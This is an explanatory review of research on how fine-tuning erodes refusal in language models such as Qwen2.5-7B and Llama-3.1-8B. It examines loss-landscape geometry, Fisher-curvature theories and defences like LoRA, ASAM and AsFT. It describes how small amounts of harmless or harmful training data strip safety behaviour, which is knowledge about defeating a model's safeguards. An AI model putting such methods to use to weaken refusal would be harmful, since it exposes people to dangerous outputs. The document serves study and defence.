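Chen and colleagues call the landscape along random directions the most-case landscape, since nearly all random directions look alike. The worst-case landscape follows the most damaging direction, which they find by training the displacement to raise the loss. They saw no basin in that direction, and the smallest step they plotted destroyed every ability they measured.

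They connect the two with a theorem from research on robust image classifiers. Add normal noise of size σ to every weight and let p be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, under that noise. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance r in any direction, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A wider most-case basin allows a larger σ, and so guarantees more in the worst case.

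For refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the paper uses p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003. With these values, the formula guarantees a score of at least 0.83 after a move of 0.001 and 0.61 after a move of 0.003. At 0.01, which the paper gives as the radius of the guaranteed region, the guaranteed score is only 0.02.

That radius is tiny compared with the basin. Noise of 0.003 on each of 7 billion weights adds up to a total displacement of 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251, but it moves the weights by only about 0.003 along any single direction. A move of 0.01 in one direction is therefore well outside the range the noise covers. The guarantee also applies to the score averaged over noise, whereas people use the model without noise.

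Actual fine-tuning falls between the two distances. One run on ordinary instructions moved Qwen2.5-7B by 3.1, and one run on harmful examples moved it by 0.07. Chen and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning preserves a model's abilities if it stays inside the most-case basin.

The paper's own table gives a strong reason for doubt. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper describes as unable to hold a conversation, is at a distance of only 26 from the chat version. All the training that taught the model to converse and refuse moved it only about a tenth of the basin's radius, so fine-tuning could undo that training without coming near the basin's edge.

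### What random noise misses

Suppose a model has a billion weights and its refusal depends on 100 sensitive directions, each with curvature 1,000. A random step of length 1 has an average squared component of one billionth along each direction. The expected rise in the refusal loss is therefore

½ × 100 × 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.00005.

A step of the same length along one sensitive direction raises the loss by ½ × 1,000 = 500. The quadratic formula would become inaccurate long before a real loss rose that much, but for short steps too, a step along the sensitive direction raises the loss ten million times as much as a random step of equal length. A random step would have to be about 3,200 times as long to raise the loss by the same amount.

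*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves the general rule that the expected damage from a short random step of a given length depends only on the average curvature, which a few steep directions barely affect.

Raising the temperature would not reveal the steep directions either, because the average loss at a given temperature does not depend on curvature. Isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, measures how far the weights can typically move before the loss rises much. Fine-tuning is dangerous when it moves them in one of the few steep directions, where even a small change raises the loss sharply.

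Chen and colleagues report that random noise with a total length of about 56 raised the loss of a version of GPT-2 on web text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on another collection of web text moved the weights only about 0.56 but raised the loss to 3.51, an increase over 20 times as large. These figures contradict the paper's claim that random noise gives an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning, at least when both move the weights the same distance.

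Resistance to noise can still help rank models, as it did with pretraining checkpoints. Chen and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-2, adding random noise to its weights at every step. After the same move of 0.56, its loss rose by only 0.04, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary model. But the ranking is not strict. A copy trained with a mild form of dropout, which adds noise to the network's activity, withstood random noise better than the ordinary model but forgot more at most of the fine-tuning distances they measured.

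### How fine-tuning could bend into the steep directions

Springer and colleagues try to explain why unrelated fine-tuning affects refusal when a random step in the weights would almost never do so. They measure steepness with the Fisher information matrix F. This is the outer product of the gradient of an answer's log-probability with itself, averaged over prompts and the model's answers. A small change Δ in the weights shifts the model's distribution over answers by a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ.

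The argument needs three conditions. Low-rank sensitivity means F has a few large eigenvalues and the rest add up to almost nothing, so only a few directions matter for safety. Initial orthogonality means the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss starts with almost no component along these directions. Curvature coupling means the gradient turns towards these directions as the weights move, with strength γ > 0.

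With no noise and very small steps, the weights after a training time t have moved by

−tg + ½t²Hg + terms in t³ and beyond,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Initial orthogonality removes the first term from the sensitive directions. The second remains, and its size there is at least γt²/2 once each direction is weighted by the square root of its curvature. Safety damage is half the square of that, which is γ²t⁴/8. (The published law contains an extra factor for the curvature, which γ already includes.)

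A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be ½ × 1,000 × y², so only y matters for refusal, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.1xy. At x = y = 0, the fine-tuning gradient points entirely along x, so someone who checked only that gradient would judge the training safe. But as x grows, a slope of size 0.1x appears along y. After training for time t, x is about t and y is about 0.05t². The safety loss is then about 1.25t⁴, which is 0.000125 at t = 0.1 and 1.25 at t = 1.

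The law holds only if the first gradient is almost exactly orthogonal to the y direction. If the gradient moved y at a steady rate of just 0.01, it would contribute more to y than the bending does until t = 0.2, and the early damage would grow as t² instead.

More seriously, the proof subtracts an error term that can be as large as a constant times t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative where the law is supposed to hold.

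This gap matters because the law can fail. Suppose refusal depends on y − 0.05x² instead of y, so that the safe settings form a curved valley. All three conditions still hold at the start, but the weights now follow the valley. At t = 1 the damage is about 0.000008 instead of 1.25. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate, but only if the coupling outweighs the rotation, which it does not here.

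The paper therefore proves that curvature can move the weights in directions that the first gradient avoids. It does not prove that this must make the model less safe, although Springer and colleagues call the decline structurally inevitable. Another appendix relaxes the assumption that the model starts out perfectly aligned, but still assumes that no small change to its initial weights can noticeably improve its safety.

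### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is low-rank, along with a simpler prediction about damage. They estimated F from 100 safe answers in two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, after compressing each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues of F fell off steeply, partly because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

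They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, and another language model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and LLaMA 1.11. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the scores to 3.42 and 1.38. Fine-tuning instead on bad medical advice, a dataset also used to produce emergent misalignment, raised them to 3.86 and 3.65.

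To explain the differences, the team calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each run, where Δ is the change in the weights. In full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. It failed on 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they tended to break safety, and it did not clearly work for LoRA.

The overlap score is the usual quadratic estimate of damage, so its success supports the idea that some directions are sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuning path started out in those directions or curved into them later. The team did not measure the coupling γ, which would take too much compute, or track damage over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested in these experiments. The score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so a developer could use it to screen a finished model but not to reject a dataset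 before training.

The results are also evidence that fine-tuning doesn't inevitably weaken refusal. After LoRA fine-tuning on either the mathematics problems or a set of dialogue summaries, LLaMA scored 1.10, no worse than before.

### Losing refusal to harmless examples and getting it back

Guo and colleagues studied larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, some of them with extra safety training. The Llama model that answered 85.7% of harmful requests after 100 harmless examples had also lost some general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 52.5%. In Qwen, the loss of refusal is easier to separate from a loss of general ability. After the same treatment, the Qwen model with the same extra safety training answered 72.4% of harmful requests, but its MMLU score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%.

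One explanation for such failures is that a few harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model on the 100 examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data. It then answered 54.2% of harmful requests, against 83.0% after training on 100 random examples. Under another ranking, one of the three Llama versions did worse after training on the selected examples than on random ones. Avoiding examples that clearly conflict with refusal at the start of training helps somewhat but does not protect refusal. This would fit a training path that bends toward the sensitive directions later, though the researchers did not test whether the selected gradients were orthogonal to those directions.

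The team also estimated Fisher matrices, using 100 prompts for refusal and 100 science questions for comparison. The top direction held 49% of the measured curvature for refusal and 27% for the science questions, so refusal is moderately more concentrated. Extra safety training lowered the largest refusal curvatures about a hundredfold in most layers. Harmless fine-tuning then raised the largest refusal curvature in part of the last layer by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for the science questions.

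Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the last layers sharp again and so disrupts the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. But the curvature may be a symptom of weakened refusal rather than its cause. They built the matrix from gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which are tiny when the model is almost certain to refuse and grow once it is not. The curvature would therefore rise even if something else had weakened refusal. The heated classifier showed the same link between loss and curvature, but this link does not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers while the middle layers became flatter.

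Another experiment copied the safe model's internal activity into the fine-tuned model at the point where it chooses its first word. Copying the last layer's activity restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weak evidence about where the damage is, because the model calculates its word scores almost directly from that activity. Replacing it nearly replaces the answer, whichever layer caused the change. A more informative result is that refusal words still gained strength in the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but compliance words gained more.

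After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal, reducing the share of harmful requests that the model answered to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the answer with a short apology, which changes no weights, also lowered the share from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

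Fine-tuning had therefore left much of what refusal needs in place. It is harder to tell how much the safety examples restored and how much they taught afresh. Giving the same 10 or 50 examples to a model that had never learned to refuse would provide a baseline. A model that refused everything would also score zero, and tests such as MMLU might not reveal this. The fast recovery suggests that a short downhill path led back to refusal once the loss included it again, so a high barrier probably did not separate the two states.

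### Defences that use the geometry

If a few steep directions make refusal fragile, a developer can try to keep fine-tuning from moving the weights along them, or look for flatter regions. Guo and colleagues tested LoRA, which restricts the form of the update, and ASAM, a training method that seeks flat regions of the loss. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered by the Llama model with the most extra safety training.

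| Fine-tuning method | 100 harmless examples | 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% |

LoRA protected refusal best, but the protection weakened as training went on. The protection also depends on the model and the settings. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, training on the mathematics problems made Qwen3-1.7B slightly more harmful with LoRA (3.63) than with full fine-tuning (3.42), though the LoRA run went through the data three times instead of once.

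Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, use the weights themselves to decide which way is safe. They subtract the weights of the unaligned model from those of the aligned one and call the difference the alignment direction. During fine-tuning, they minimise

task loss + λ × |part of the update at right angles to the alignment direction|²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no safety examples, only the two sets of weights.

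They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which between 0 and 20% were harmful. With ordinary training, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.4% with no harmful examples to 17.6% with 10% harmful examples and 46.8% with 20%. The penalty reduced that 46.8% to 6.0%. Averaged over five mixtures, it reduced unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1%, and accuracy on the new task was about the same (83.8% against 83.3%). Safe LoRA, an older method that projects the finished update onto the alignment direction, reduced unsafe answers to 6.8% but lost over two points of accuracy. When all the examples were harmless, the penalty could help little because ordinary training already produced few unsafe answers.

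The geometric explanation is weaker than the results. Yang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moves the weights almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, and they describe such moves as the dangerous ones. But in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every direction is almost at right angles to any given one. That includes the random directions along which Peng and colleagues found the safety basin, so only a few of the directions at right angles can be steep.

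If alignment is treated as a single direction, the penalty covers all but one dimension of the update and works much like a limit on how far the weights can move. The closest comparison in the paper is Lisa, which also keeps the weights near a reference point. Its better version averaged 14.5% unsafe answers, with 79.9% accuracy. AsFT did much better, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Penalising the whole update, at a strength that gives the same accuracy, would show how much the alignment direction contributes.

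Developers can also include safe examples in the training loss to preserve the old behaviour. When Peng and colleagues mixed an equal number of safe examples into the harmful set, LLaMA2 stayed inside its safety basin and kept refusing. Developers need suitable examples for this, but they do not have to estimate which directions are steep, because the gradient of the safe examples counteracts a move in a steep direction as soon as refusal begins to weaken.
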